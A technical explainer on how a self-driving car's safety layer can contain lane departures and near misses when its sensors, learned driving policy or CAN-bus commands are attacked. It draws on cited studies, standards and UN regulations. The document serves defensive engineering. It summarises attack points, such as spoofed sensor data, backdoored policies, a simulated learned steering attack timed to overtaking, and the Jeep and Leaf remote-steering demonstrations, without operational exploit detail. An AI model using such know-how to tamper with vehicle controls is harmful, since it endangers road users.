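# Containing lane departures and near misses when a self-driving car's sensors or controls are attacked

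## How driving commands reach the wheels and where an attacker can change them

A computer steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car. In many designs, the core of the computer's program is a learned policy, a model trained on recorded driving or in simulation to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. An attacker can feed false data to the sensors, alter the model, or change the commands on their way to the steering and brakes. The car may then cross a lane boundary when no lane change was intended (a lane departure) or come very close to another vehicle in time or distance (a near miss). Designers have to choose the threshold for a near miss.

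Carmakers try to keep attackers out. Some designs also include a safety layer, a separate component that checks, limits or replaces the policy's commands while the car is driving. It is meant to produce a contained failure, in which the corruption occurs but its physical effect stays within bounds the designers set in advance.

### From the camera to the steering motor

Computer driving is a loop. Cameras record images, and LiDAR, a sensor that times laser pulses, measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The policy combines these readings with the car's speed and position to output steering and acceleration commands. The car moves, the sensors record a slightly different scene, and the cycle starts again.

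*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each stage in a simulated car. The car's LiDAR measures distance along 72 beams, out to 60 metres. Ten times a second, the policy outputs two values between −1 and 1. The first sets the steering angle, up to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) to either side. The second sets the acceleration, from braking at 4 metres per second squared to speeding up at 2.5. Both values then pass through a safety layer, which leaves them unchanged while its measure of risk is low and mixes in a more cautious command as the risk rises. A human can override the result.

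*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares end-to-end driving, where a single network maps camera images to commands, with modular driving, where separate programs plan a route, choose a manoeuvre, draw a path and track it. A safety layer can compare a modular car's actual motion with its planned path, but an end-to-end network produces no such path unless its designers add one.

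The policy's output must travel to the motors. A modern car has dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, for the brakes, steering, sensors, entertainment and other systems. For decades, most of them have exchanged messages over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Bosch released in 1986. The units share a pair of wires, which saves a great deal of cable. Every unit on the bus receives every message, and each message carries an identifier that marks its content and priority. If two units start to transmit together, the message with the lower identifier goes first.

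It also left the messages without proof of origin. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) points out that any control unit can transmit under another unit's identifier. *SoK* (2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security by Serag, Tang and colleagues, explains why adding proof afterwards is awkward. A classic CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data. AUTOSAR, the industry's software standard, suggests 24 bits for an authentication code, which leaves 40 for everything else. Keys are a harder problem. Because all units listen to the same broadcast, it is efficient for a group of them to share one key, but an attacker who controls any member of the group can then impersonate the rest.

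Serag and colleagues find effective defences against seven of the ten kinds of attack on message integrity in CAN. They trace most of the remaining problems to shared wiring in general, so switching to a newer bus would not be enough by itself. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, the planned successor, whose core rules also keep every known weakness of the older versions. An attacker must already control a computer inside the car to exploit the new flaws. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to correct the standard.

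The control units for power steering, throttle and brakes sit at the far end of the bus and turn messages into force. A power-steering motor can put more torque on the wheel than a driver can, so manufacturers cap the torque that driver-assistance commands can request, usually according to the car's speed. The control channel is the path from the policy to these actuators.

### Four points of corruption

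The first place an attacker can intervene is the sensor data, by changing what the sensors report or how the car's software interprets it. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US road-safety regulator, lists false GPS signals, altered road signs, blinded cameras, and the jamming or spoofing of LiDAR and radar. In one of the tests by Wasif and colleagues, the false data show a solid object four metres ahead of the car, and a driving policy that was working correctly would brake hard for it.

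The next point of attack is the policy itself. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks that mislead a trained policy through its inputs from attacks on the learning process. Attacks on the learning process can leave the model generally bad at driving, or good at driving except when a particular trigger appears, which is known as a backdoor. A backdoor is harder for testers to detect because the car may pass every ordinary test.

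The remaining two points are on the control channel, one before the safety layer and one after it. Deliberately changing steering or acceleration commands at either point is an actuator attack. Wasif and colleagues simulate an attack before the safety layer by adding an error of up to half the full steering or acceleration range to the policy's output for five seconds at a time. After the safety layer, an attacker can change the command or control the actuator's own computer. Serag and colleagues give the example of a compromised brake unit that reports false values under its own, legitimate identifier. Because the message looks normal, it can be detected only by comparing it with the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

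We use "compromised policy" broadly to mean one whose output can no longer be trusted, whether the problem is in its inputs, weights or commands. In the table, we assume that the attacker has reached only one point.

| Point of corruption | What remains trustworthy |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | The policy's and safety layer's software, the control channel, and any sensor outside the attacker's reach |
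| The policy itself | The sensors, the safety layer and the path from it to the actuators |
| Link between policy and safety layer | The sensors, the policy's original output, the safety layer and everything after it |
| Link between safety layer and actuator | The sensors, the policy and the safety layer's decision, though that decision no longer governs the wheels; limits inside the steering and brake units still apply if those units are intact |

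A real attack can span more than one row. Some sensor readings travel over the same bus as the commands, so an intruder on that bus may be able to falsify both. For this reason, NHTSA suggests dedicated connections for critical sensors.

### Demonstrations on production cars

Researchers have shown that outsiders can influence the steering or brakes of cars sold to the public. In the best-known case, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wirelessly controlled functions of a Jeep Cherokee on the road, including its braking and steering, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles from model years 2013 to 2015. In its filing, as NHTSA recorded it, the company acknowledged that the flaw could allow outsiders to manipulate networked vehicle control systems. The company knew of no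 injuries or accidents from the flaw.

Ten years later, the security firm PCAutomotive presented a similar result for a Nissan Leaf built in 2020. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the firm's researchers turned the steering wheel remotely, even while the car was moving. It also lists doors, lights and mirrors among the functions they controlled, but not the brakes or throttle. Nissan had confirmed the findings in January 2024 and declined to discuss specific countermeasures.

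The two demonstrations show that a path from outside the car to its steering has existed in mass-produced vehicles, but they are poor evidence of how common such paths are. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, describes a study of 413 reported flaws in automotive software that is more relevant to that question but does not answer it. The largest share of the flaws, 36.2 percent, was in external applications, such as phone apps and online services. Only 17 relevant flaws from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Many of the 413 may give no access to driving controls, and the researchers could not estimate what share of cars an attacker could take over.

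### Prevention, detection and containment

Prevention stops the attacker from changing a command, for example with a barrier between the entertainment system and the brakes or an authentication code on steering messages. Detection means recognising that a change has occurred, for instance because messages arrive at the wrong rate or the car turns more sharply than the planned path requires. Containment limits what the car physically does while the change lasts.

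Prevention has to work for a long time, because NHTSA notes that an average vehicle stays on the road for over a decade, and in that time its software will face attacks that nobody had thought of when the car left the factory. Detection can miss attacks or catch them late, as Wu and colleagues illustrate with a common type of monitor. The monitor predicts how the car should move, compares the prediction with the observed motion, and raises an alarm when the average error over a time window passes a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough to tolerate ordinary prediction errors, so an attacker who stays below it triggers no alarm. An attacker who exceeds it can still control the car until the average error passes the threshold. Even then, the alarm doesn't change what the wheels do unless some component acts on it.

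Some containment measures do not depend on detecting an attack. A cap on how fast the steering angle can change limits every command, including false ones, but it also limits a genuine emergency swerve. NHTSA assumes in its guidance that some vehicle systems could be compromised, and asks that vehicles "take appropriate and safe actions, even when an attack is successful". Once a car has detected an attack, NHTSA calls for it to move, where appropriate, to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state for a car that cannot safely continue its trip.

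### Why an attack is not just another fault

Carmakers have long experience with parts that break, so their engineers can estimate how often a steering sensor fails, fit two of them, and rely on the low probability that both fail in the same second. That low probability doesn't apply to attacks, because two copies of the same software have the same flaws, and someone who can corrupt one can often corrupt the other at the same time. The attacker also chooses the timing, size and direction of the disturbance.

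How much that choice is worth can be worked out from the steering rule in the simulations by Wu and colleagues. Every tenth of a second, the new steering command equals 0.9 times the previous command plus 0.1 times the sum of the policy's adjustment and the attacker's addition. With δ for the attacker's addition, a single step shifts the command by only 0.1δ. If the attacker holds δ constant, however, the shift after *n* steps is δ(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which comes to 65 percent of δ after one second and 93 percent after two and a half. Suppose instead that the additions vary at random between −δ and δ. They mostly cancel, and the typical shift settles at about 13 percent of δ. The same maximum push thus has roughly seven times the effect when it keeps to one direction. (Both figures leave out the policy's own corrections, which reduce the shift.)

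The timing of an attack also matters. The simulated attacker waits until the car is overtaking another vehicle on a motorway, then pushes the steering to cause a side collision. It has no access to the policy's internal workings and learned when and how to push by trial and error in the simulator. At the largest permitted push, an attacker with a camera cut the driving score of an end-to-end policy by 84 percent. A version with only a motion sensor, which could not detect the traffic, was less consistent but still effective. Wu and colleagues found that the learned attack did far better than simpler ones, including random steering noise at random times.

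These results come from one road scenario in one simulator, so the percentages will not carry over to a real car, though their ordering very probably will. Passing a test with random steering noise shows that a safety layer copes with a fault. To judge the layer against an attacker, a designer has to assume the worst timing and direction for any disturbance the attacker can produce. The University of Waterloo thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* observes that both natural and deliberate disturbances can destabilise a learned policy, so the layer must handle faults as well as attacks.

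### Who can take over

The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the car must handle its own failures and may have nobody on board who can drive.

The safety layer in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, leaves much to the driver. A small circuit board between the driving computer and the CAN bus passes or blocks control messages, and pressing the brake pedal stops them at once. None of this depends on the neural network. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives the underlying principle: "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* also requires that the car not change its trajectory too quickly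 for the driver to react.

That requirement matters because people react slowly. Wu and colleagues take 2.5 seconds as an average driver's reaction time. In that time, their simulated car, moving at 16 metres per second, travels 40 metres and receives 25 steering commands. The safety layer has to keep the car in bounds for that long even when the driver is alert. An attacker beyond the layer, close to the steering motor, may be able to keep steering the car after the driver has hit the brake.

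In driverless operation, no one can take over immediately. A passenger may have no controls, and a remote operator needs time to understand the situation. Doing nothing is therefore no longer safe, because a car that stops steering will leave its lane at the next bend. The safety layer has to keep driving until the car has stopped somewhere acceptable. To do that, it needs brakes and steering that still respond to its commands, and some information about the road that the attacker has not falsified.

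## Deciding what counts as a contained failure

A pass criterion for a contained failure has to state, before the first test, what to measure, how far the car may stray, for how long, and in what condition the trip must end. Designers who set these limits after a test can see that the car crossed the line by 20 centimetres and decide that 20 centimetres is fine.

Official rules set few of these numbers. Session reports attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) record a co-chair of the drafting group explaining in March 2026 that the new UN rules on automated driving rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on monitoring in service, the manufacturer's own safety management and a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Designers therefore have to choose most of the thresholds themselves and defend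 them.

### Hazards and accidents

Crashes alone are a poor measure of containment, because whether one happens depends on who else is on the road. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes crashes from hazards in its analysis, done for NHTSA, of a generic system that steers continuously to hold a car in its lane. It treats a crash as the loss to prevent, and defines a hazard as a state of the car that leads to a crash if the surroundings are bad enough. It identifies five hazards.

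| Hazard | An attack that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Too little steering, so that the car leaves its lane or the road | Suppressing steering commands in a bend |
| Too much steering, so that the car leaves its lane or the road | Adding a steady push to the steering command |
| Lane centering stops without warning | Crashing the computer that runs it |
| Car and driver hand over control badly | Blocking the driver's attempt to switch the system off |
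| Lane centering obstructs another system | Sending steering requests that work against stability control |

The right-hand column goes beyond the work of Becker and colleagues, who studied electronic faults. They turn each hazard into a safety goal: prevent insufficient steering, prevent excessive steering, prevent unexpected loss of the system, ensure a proper handover, and coordinate with the car's other systems.

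A safety layer controls the car but not its surroundings, so it is fairer to judge the layer by hazards, such as lane departures, than by crashes. Drifting half a metre across a line is harmless on an empty road at night but could be fatal beside a lorry. If testers count only crashes, they will pass a layer that avoided them by luck, even though an attacker can wait until a lorry is alongside.

Becker and colleagues rate each hazard by the method of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). Exposure rises from E0 to E4 with the likelihood of the car being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A look-up table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from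 A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. For example, if a car travelling at more than 100 km/h on a divided road drifts into a rigid roadside object while its driver is not paying attention, the hazard is rated S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give a D.

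In an analysis that assumes no limit on the system's steering torque, excessive steering gets a D rating at every level of automation. The other hazards get a B when an attentive driver is supervising and a D when nobody is ready to take over.

Exposure is normally rated lower for rare situations, but that reduction doesn't hold if an attacker can wait for the rare situation, as the simulated attacker of Wu and colleagues did by waiting for an overtaking manoeuvre. Exposure should then be E4. Becker and colleagues already assume C3 for Levels 4 and 5, since some of these cars may have no steering wheel. The overall rating then depends only on severity, and is B for light injuries, C for severe ones and D for life-threatening ones.

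They also list six example safe states, meaning conditions without unreasonable risk that the car can move to after a fault:

- drive on with restrictions, such as a lower speed;
- fall back to a simpler system that only nudges or warns;
- switch lane centering off after a set period;
- switch it off at once;
- slow down and steer to the roadside;
- slow down and stop in the lane, with hazard lights on.

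Switching off automated steering at once is appropriate only when the driver is attentive. In the example tests, an engineer injects a fault while the car is heading towards a lane boundary, and the car has to stay in its lane or move to a suitable safe state. If the driver is inattentive, the car may have to keep steering for some seconds before it hands over. Becker and colleagues do not specify how many seconds, so a pass criterion has to set the number.

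In May, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published a newer standard, ISO 19725, which sets a similar bound for steer-by-wire cars, in which no mechanical part connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Its first safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to prevent self-steering, an unintended change in the steering angle. Possible causes include failures in sensors, communication, control and actuators, the same path an attacker would use. The other four goals are to prevent loss of steering, loss of the forces the driver feels through the wheel, a blocked steering wheel, and a mismatch between the steering wheel and road wheel angles.

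After a fault that could cause self-steering, it must still be possible to keep the car in its lane. The steering has to keep working, with the faulty parts isolated, until the car reaches its safe state, when it has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. At 10 km/h, the car has about a thirtieth of the kinetic energy it has at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), the speed of the car Wu and colleagues simulated.

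ISO 19725 covers only manual driving with the driver holding the wheel. It has no requirements for automated steering and does not address hands-free misuse. A designer of a driverless car can use its lane criterion and its principle of steering until the car is slow, but not the evidence that drivers can control a given fault, because that evidence depends on their hands already being on the wheel.

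### Distance and time to the line

To measure a lane departure, testers need a point on the car and an edge of the lane marking. A strict rule counts any part of the car that crosses the marking's inner edge, and a mirror usually gets there before a tyre. UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, uses the outer edge of the front tyre and the outer edge of the marking. It therefore lets the car drift further before counting a departure, by the mirror's overhang plus the width of the marking.

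Time to line crossing is the remaining distance to the line, *d*, divided by the car's sideways speed. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If it is travelling at 16 metres per second and pointing two degrees away from the direction of the lane, it moves sideways at 0.56 metres per second and reaches the line in 1.4 seconds.

This formula assumes a constant sideways speed, but a steering attack makes that speed rise. Suppose an attacker turns the front wheels of the same car by one degree and holds them there. In a simple model with 2.7 metres between the axles, the car accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared and crosses the line after one second. At the start, while the car still points straight ahead, the formula gives an infinite time. Half a second later it gives 0.7 seconds, when only 0.5 remain. For steering attacks,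 solving *d* = *vt* + ½*at*² for the time *t* gives a better estimate, where *v* is the sideways speed and *a* is the sideways acceleration.

Distance works better as the pass criterion because testers can measure it directly rather than predict it. Time to line crossing helps compare runs in which the car never reached the line, since one car may have turned back with two seconds left and another with a fifth of a second.

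In the 2023 lane-support tests run by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, the car drifted towards a line at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second, and the lane-keeping system had to stop it no more than 0.3 metres beyond the line's inner edge. At the edge of the road, the limit was 0.1 metres. These distances are a reasonable starting point for a safety layer, but the drift speeds are those of a drowsy driver. In the one-degree attack, the car exceeds 0.5 metres per second after 0.3 seconds and is moving sideways at 1.6 metres per second when it reaches the line, so a car that passes the Euro NCAP test could fail badly against the attack.

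Warning the driver will not keep the car within a 0.3-metre limit either. Becker and colleagues cite a study of lane-departure warnings in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a sound or vibration. The furthest any car went beyond the lane was about a metre.

### Near misses

Time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, is the usual measure of a near miss. A car travelling at 16 metres per second, 10 metres behind a lorry travelling at 12, has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. If both travel at 16 with five metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, although the car would probably hit the lorry if the lorry braked. This risk shows up in the following gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, which is 0.3 seconds here.

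When paths cross, testers need a third measure, post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. For example, it is 0.8 seconds if a cyclist clears a junction that long before the car arrives. Testers can calculate it only after both have passed, so they can use it to score a run but not to trigger the brakes. For a vehicle alongside the car, the sideways distance between them is enough.

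Thresholds differ with the purpose. The US Federal Highway Administration's Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, a program that counts conflicts in simulated traffic, has default limits of 1.5 seconds for time to collision and 5 seconds for post-encroachment time. A 5-second limit includes much ordinary city driving. That is fine when planners compare two junction designs, but anyone counting near misses would want a limit closer to one second.

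A fixed time-to-collision threshold also ignores the longer time needed to stop at higher closing speeds. UN Regulation No. 157 uses a threshold that rises with closing speed in its rule for a vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for the delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds.

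Designers can put their own car's braking into the same formula. Wasif and colleagues' simulated car brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so at the same closing speed it needs 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision by braking alone. Testers using a fixed limit of 1.5 seconds would record no near miss at 1.55 seconds, even though braking alone could no longer prevent a collision.

The regulation also sets following gaps for normal driving, such as 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h in its original version. A car below that gap is following too closely but has not yet had a near miss. Half a second would be a defensible limit for a near miss.

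All these measurements have to come from instruments the attacker cannot reach. If the attack hides a pedestrian from the car's sensors, the car's own log will show no encounter. A simulator provides the true positions, and on a test track, engineers can fit separate positioning equipment to every vehicle.

### An ordered scale of outcomes

An ordered scale of outcomes gives designers more information than a pass or fail result. A defence layer that lets a car touch the lane line is better than one that lets it reach the verge, even if both fail to meet the target. The scale records that difference, and designers can still choose which levels pass.

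| Level | Outcome | What puts a run at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Margin kept | The car stays at least a stated distance inside both lines |
| 1 | Line touched and lane regained | The car uses up that distance or crosses a line, and returns within a time limit |
| 2 | Near miss | A time or distance to another road user falls below its threshold, or the car is still outside its lane at the time limit |
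| 3 | Road left | A wheel passes the edge of the paved road |
| 4 | Collision | The car touches a road user or an object |

Each run gets the highest level it reaches. The order of levels 2 and 3 is debatable, since rolling slowly onto a grass verge may endanger fewer people than passing within a few centimetres of a cyclist. Leaving the road ranks higher here because the car's steering and brakes are designed for the road surface, and because rigid objects often stand nearby. For city streets with wide pavements and many cyclists, a designer could reasonably reverse the order, as long as they decide before seeing the results.

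The level doesn't show how long the failure lasted. Testers should also record the time to hazard, from the start of the attack to the first hazardous state, and the total time the car spends outside its bounds. Becker and colleagues also want the car to log the time between detecting a fault and reaching a safe state. A long interval suggests that the car responded slowly, while a weak monitor is the more likely problem if the delay came before detection.

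A car has regained its lane only if it stays there for a set time, say ten seconds, because it can approach one boundary, overcorrect and leave the lane on the other side. One analysis treats this as a form of excessive steering.

Whatever the level, a failure is contained only if the test ends in one of three states: the car is driving on, the driver is in control, or the car has reached a minimal risk condition.

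### What UN rules require when the system fails

The rules depend on who is supposed to be driving. UN Regulation No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex) covers Level 2 driver assistance, where the driver supervises the system and is expected to take over if it fails.

At Level 3, the driver needs time to take back control. Under the original version of Regulation No. 157, the car first prompts the driver to take over. If nobody responds, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, though after a severe failure it may start at once. During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car moving at 16 metres per second travels 160 metres in those ten seconds, and braking at that limit takes another four seconds and 32 metres. If an attacker has corrupted the steering commands, something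 else has to steer for the whole distance.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, but the vote did not bring them into force. Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in early December 2026. A notice dated 30 July gave the countries that are party to the agreement six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth of them do, it will be adopted and become law at the end of January 2027.

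The forum also worked on a parallel text for countries outside that system of approvals, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this text as a non-binding template that each country may turn into domestic law. Both texts cover Level 3 and above and call for the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the version on EUR-Lex, systems that monitor driver availability should not apply to these vehicles, so their designers cannot count on "driver in control" as an end state.

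The new UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where older ones use "minimal risk condition". According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a human fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over. If the person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to the mitigated risk condition. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by the engineering society SAE, proposes wording to make clear that systems with and without a human fallback must both aim for a safe place to stop when they leave the conditions they were built for.

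Where the car has to stop remains loosely defined. Under the proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stationary with the parking brake on. The document's examples range from the nearest parking space or the shoulder to a stop in the lane. BSI, the British standards body, bases the choice on the setting and the fault. In its *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road pulls onto the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward LiDAR halts at once. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) is a standard for the stopping manoeuvre, with test methods that include a human taking over.

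### Hard cases

A car that stops in a live lane scores level 0 while it is stopping, but may then sit in the dark in front of fast traffic. Becker and colleagues accept such a stop as a last resort because continuing at full speed without lane control is worse. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the UN draft would not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or conflicts on the way there. The criterion should therefore allow a stop in the lane only if the car could not have reached a better place with its remaining steering and brakes, and testers should keep watching for near misses after it stops. Without such a rule, an attacker who can trigger the stop can choose where the car blocks the road.

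If the car crosses the line for half a second, the run scores level 1, even if the next lane is empty. Nobody was in danger, but the lane was empty because of the test setup, and the layer had no part in that. A fair test would repeat the run with a vehicle alongside. If that vehicle is 1.9 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, crossing the line by 0.3 metres leaves half a metre between the two, before counting mirrors.

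A car may also cross the lane line deliberately to avoid a crash. The swerve deserves credit if the obstacle was real and the command came from a component that the attacker had not corrupted. Testers can replay the same scene in a simulator without the swerve to see whether the result would have been worse. A swerve deserves no credit if it avoids a false object, such as the one that Wasif and colleagues placed four metres ahead of their car.

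A needless emergency brake is easy to miss because the car keeps its lane and has nothing in front of it, but it endangers the car behind. Suppose a car travelling at 16 metres per second brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the driver following one second behind takes 2.5 seconds to react. By then the gap has shrunk from 16 metres to 3.5, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, and the time to collision is 0.35 seconds. The near-miss measures therefore have to cover the rear as well as the front. They also have to apply in runs without any attack, because a layer that brakes hard for no reason creates a hazard of its own.

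The most contentious case may be a driver who rescues the car by grabbing the wheel. Under Level 2 rules the driver is part of the system, so some credit is fair. How much depends on the assumed reaction time. Besides the 0.7 seconds after an alert, Becker and colleagues mention studies that suggest a distracted driver needs around ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Drivers may also react wrongly. ISO notes that when steering stops working, they tend to turn the wheel further before they think of braking. A sound rule is to count the rescue only if the car would have stayed within its bounds without the driver's help for the whole assumed reaction time. In tests of a driverless car, a rescue by the test driver counts as a failed run.

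### A criterion for one test

A combined criterion for a single steering attack might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and motorways and city streets would need different ones.

- **Situation:** the car travels at 16 metres per second in the middle of a straight 3.5-metre lane, with one vehicle alongside and another two seconds behind.
- **Attack:** for five seconds, the attacker adds any steering command up to the full range, in a direction and at a moment of its choice, on the link between the policy and the safety layer.
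- **Lane:** no part of the car goes more than 0.3 metres beyond the inner edge of the line. The car is back in its lane within one second and stays there for ten.
- **Near miss:** the distance to the vehicle alongside stays above 0.4 metres. Time to collision, to the front and to the rear, stays above the limit that the braking formula gives.
- **End state:** within 30 seconds the car is either driving on under commands that the attacker cannot change or standing on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Help from a driver does not count.
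- **Without an attack:** the layer causes no near miss in the same situation.

Runs at levels 0 and 1 pass. The verdict should rest on the worst run, not the average, because 999 runs at level 0 and one collision still average close to level 0, and an attacker will look for the conditions that led to the collision.

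## Placing the safety layer between the attacker and the actuators

A car can meet a containment criterion only if its safety layer sits on the path that the false command takes, because the layer can't stop commands that bypass it. The layer's guarantee must also hold no matter what the guarded component does. If the check is another function in the policy's program, an attacker who controls that program can delete it.

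Engineers call the dividing line a trust boundary. The car stays safe whatever the components on the untrusted side do, as long as those on the trusted side work. Designers try to keep the trusted side small because they have to verify everything on it and defend it against attack.

### What a layer can contain at each attack point

The policy turns false sensor data into a wrong but well-formed command. A safety layer between the policy and the control channel can limit this command, but it needs the positions of the lane and the other vehicles from a sensor the attacker hasn't reached to recognise the command as wrong. Hovakimyan (2025) therefore separates an unverified side of the car, which uses data from all sensors, from a verified side, which uses only data from reliable ones. A filter that removes implausible readings before they reach the policy can't stop an attack that enters after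 the filter, because it never handles commands.

If the attacker has altered the policy, the safety layer belongs between the policy and the actuators. It checks each command regardless of its origin, so it handles a command caused by a backdoor the same way as one caused by ordinary bad driving. This only works if the attacker can't get from the policy's computer into the layer.

If an attacker changes commands on the link between the policy and the safety layer, those commands still pass through the layer, which can treat them like any other bad output. The attacker could also cut the link, so the layer has to treat a missing or late message as a failure and take over.

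The safety layer can't control what happens to a command after sending it. It may detect that the car isn't doing what it commanded, but it can't correct this without another route to the brakes or steering. Moving the layer into the steering unit solves most of this problem, but the unit has data only on the motor's torque, the wheel angle and usually the car's speed. Without the lane's position, it can block a violent command but not a gentle one that steers into oncoming traffic. Most designs therefore need a layer that has information about the road, with cruder limits in the actuators behind it.

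### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Much of the work on such boundaries goes back to Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, as Crenshaw (2008) recounts. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They allow the fast program only to reorder the items, not to add, change or delete them, and then check that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

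Driving is harder because there may be no way to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to make a weaker check of whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without knowing whether they are correct.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this to a small rover that a neural network drives down a corridor. A hypervisor, a thin program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps the network in one machine and the safety functions in another. Only the safe machine can reach the motors, and it has no internet connection. One cycle of such a system runs as follows:

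1. The safe machine reads the LiDAR and sends the distances to the network.
2. The network combines them with camera images and returns a speed and a turning rate.
3. A monitor on the safe machine checks the vehicle's state and whether the network's answer arrived in time.
4. If both are in order, the network's command goes to the motors.
5. If not, the command of a simple backup controller goes there instead, until the vehicle is well clear of danger.

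The check in step 3 depends on the safe set, which contains the positions and speeds from which the backup can still keep the vehicle out of danger. The monitor must switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves this set. In a second experiment, in which a motor balances a pendulum upright, Nesti and colleagues approximate the set by an ellipsoid. They write the angles and angular velocities as a vector *x* of deviations from the balanced position and choose a matrix *P* so that the backup can recover from any state with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. The monitor switches to the backup when this value reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it drops below 0.1. The gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

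Nesti and colleagues' monitor tests the current state rather than the predicted next one, a shortcut that a car designer should not copy. A single bad command can carry the system out of the safe set before the next check. They acknowledge this but left the prediction out, partly to save computing time and partly because the problem never occurred. An attacker could make it occur. Suppose a car is 15 centimetres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.56 metres per second, with a backup that can push it back at 2 metres per second squared. The backup needs *v*²/(2*a*), or 8 centimetres, to stop the drift, so the current state passes. If the attacker then accelerates the car towards the line at the same rate for a tenth of a second, only 8 centimetres remain and the backup needs 14 to stop the car.

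The first of three properties that Sha says designers have to verify is protection, meaning that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one. Early versions of Simplex ran all their parts as ordinary application software. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that errors in the operating system or processor could then defeat the protection, and they moved part of the design into hardware. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) applied the same idea to malware. A separate programmable chip holds the backup controller, the switching logic and the connection to the sensors and motor, so an intruder with full administrator rights on the main computer can only propose commands.

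The guarantee assumes that nobody updates the system remotely. Many cars now receive updates over the air, and if the update channel can reprogram the trusted chip, an attacker could use it to bypass the boundary.

Sha's second property is timeliness, which means the simple component has to run when it is needed. In the pendulum experiment, the slowest of 10,000 round trips through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a monitor that waited for an answer would have almost no margin. The third property is that the simple component still works under every fault the designers have assumed. The Boeing 777 meets this requirement with a secondary flight controller based on the 747's control laws, which are well understood after decades of use. The newer, more complex controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

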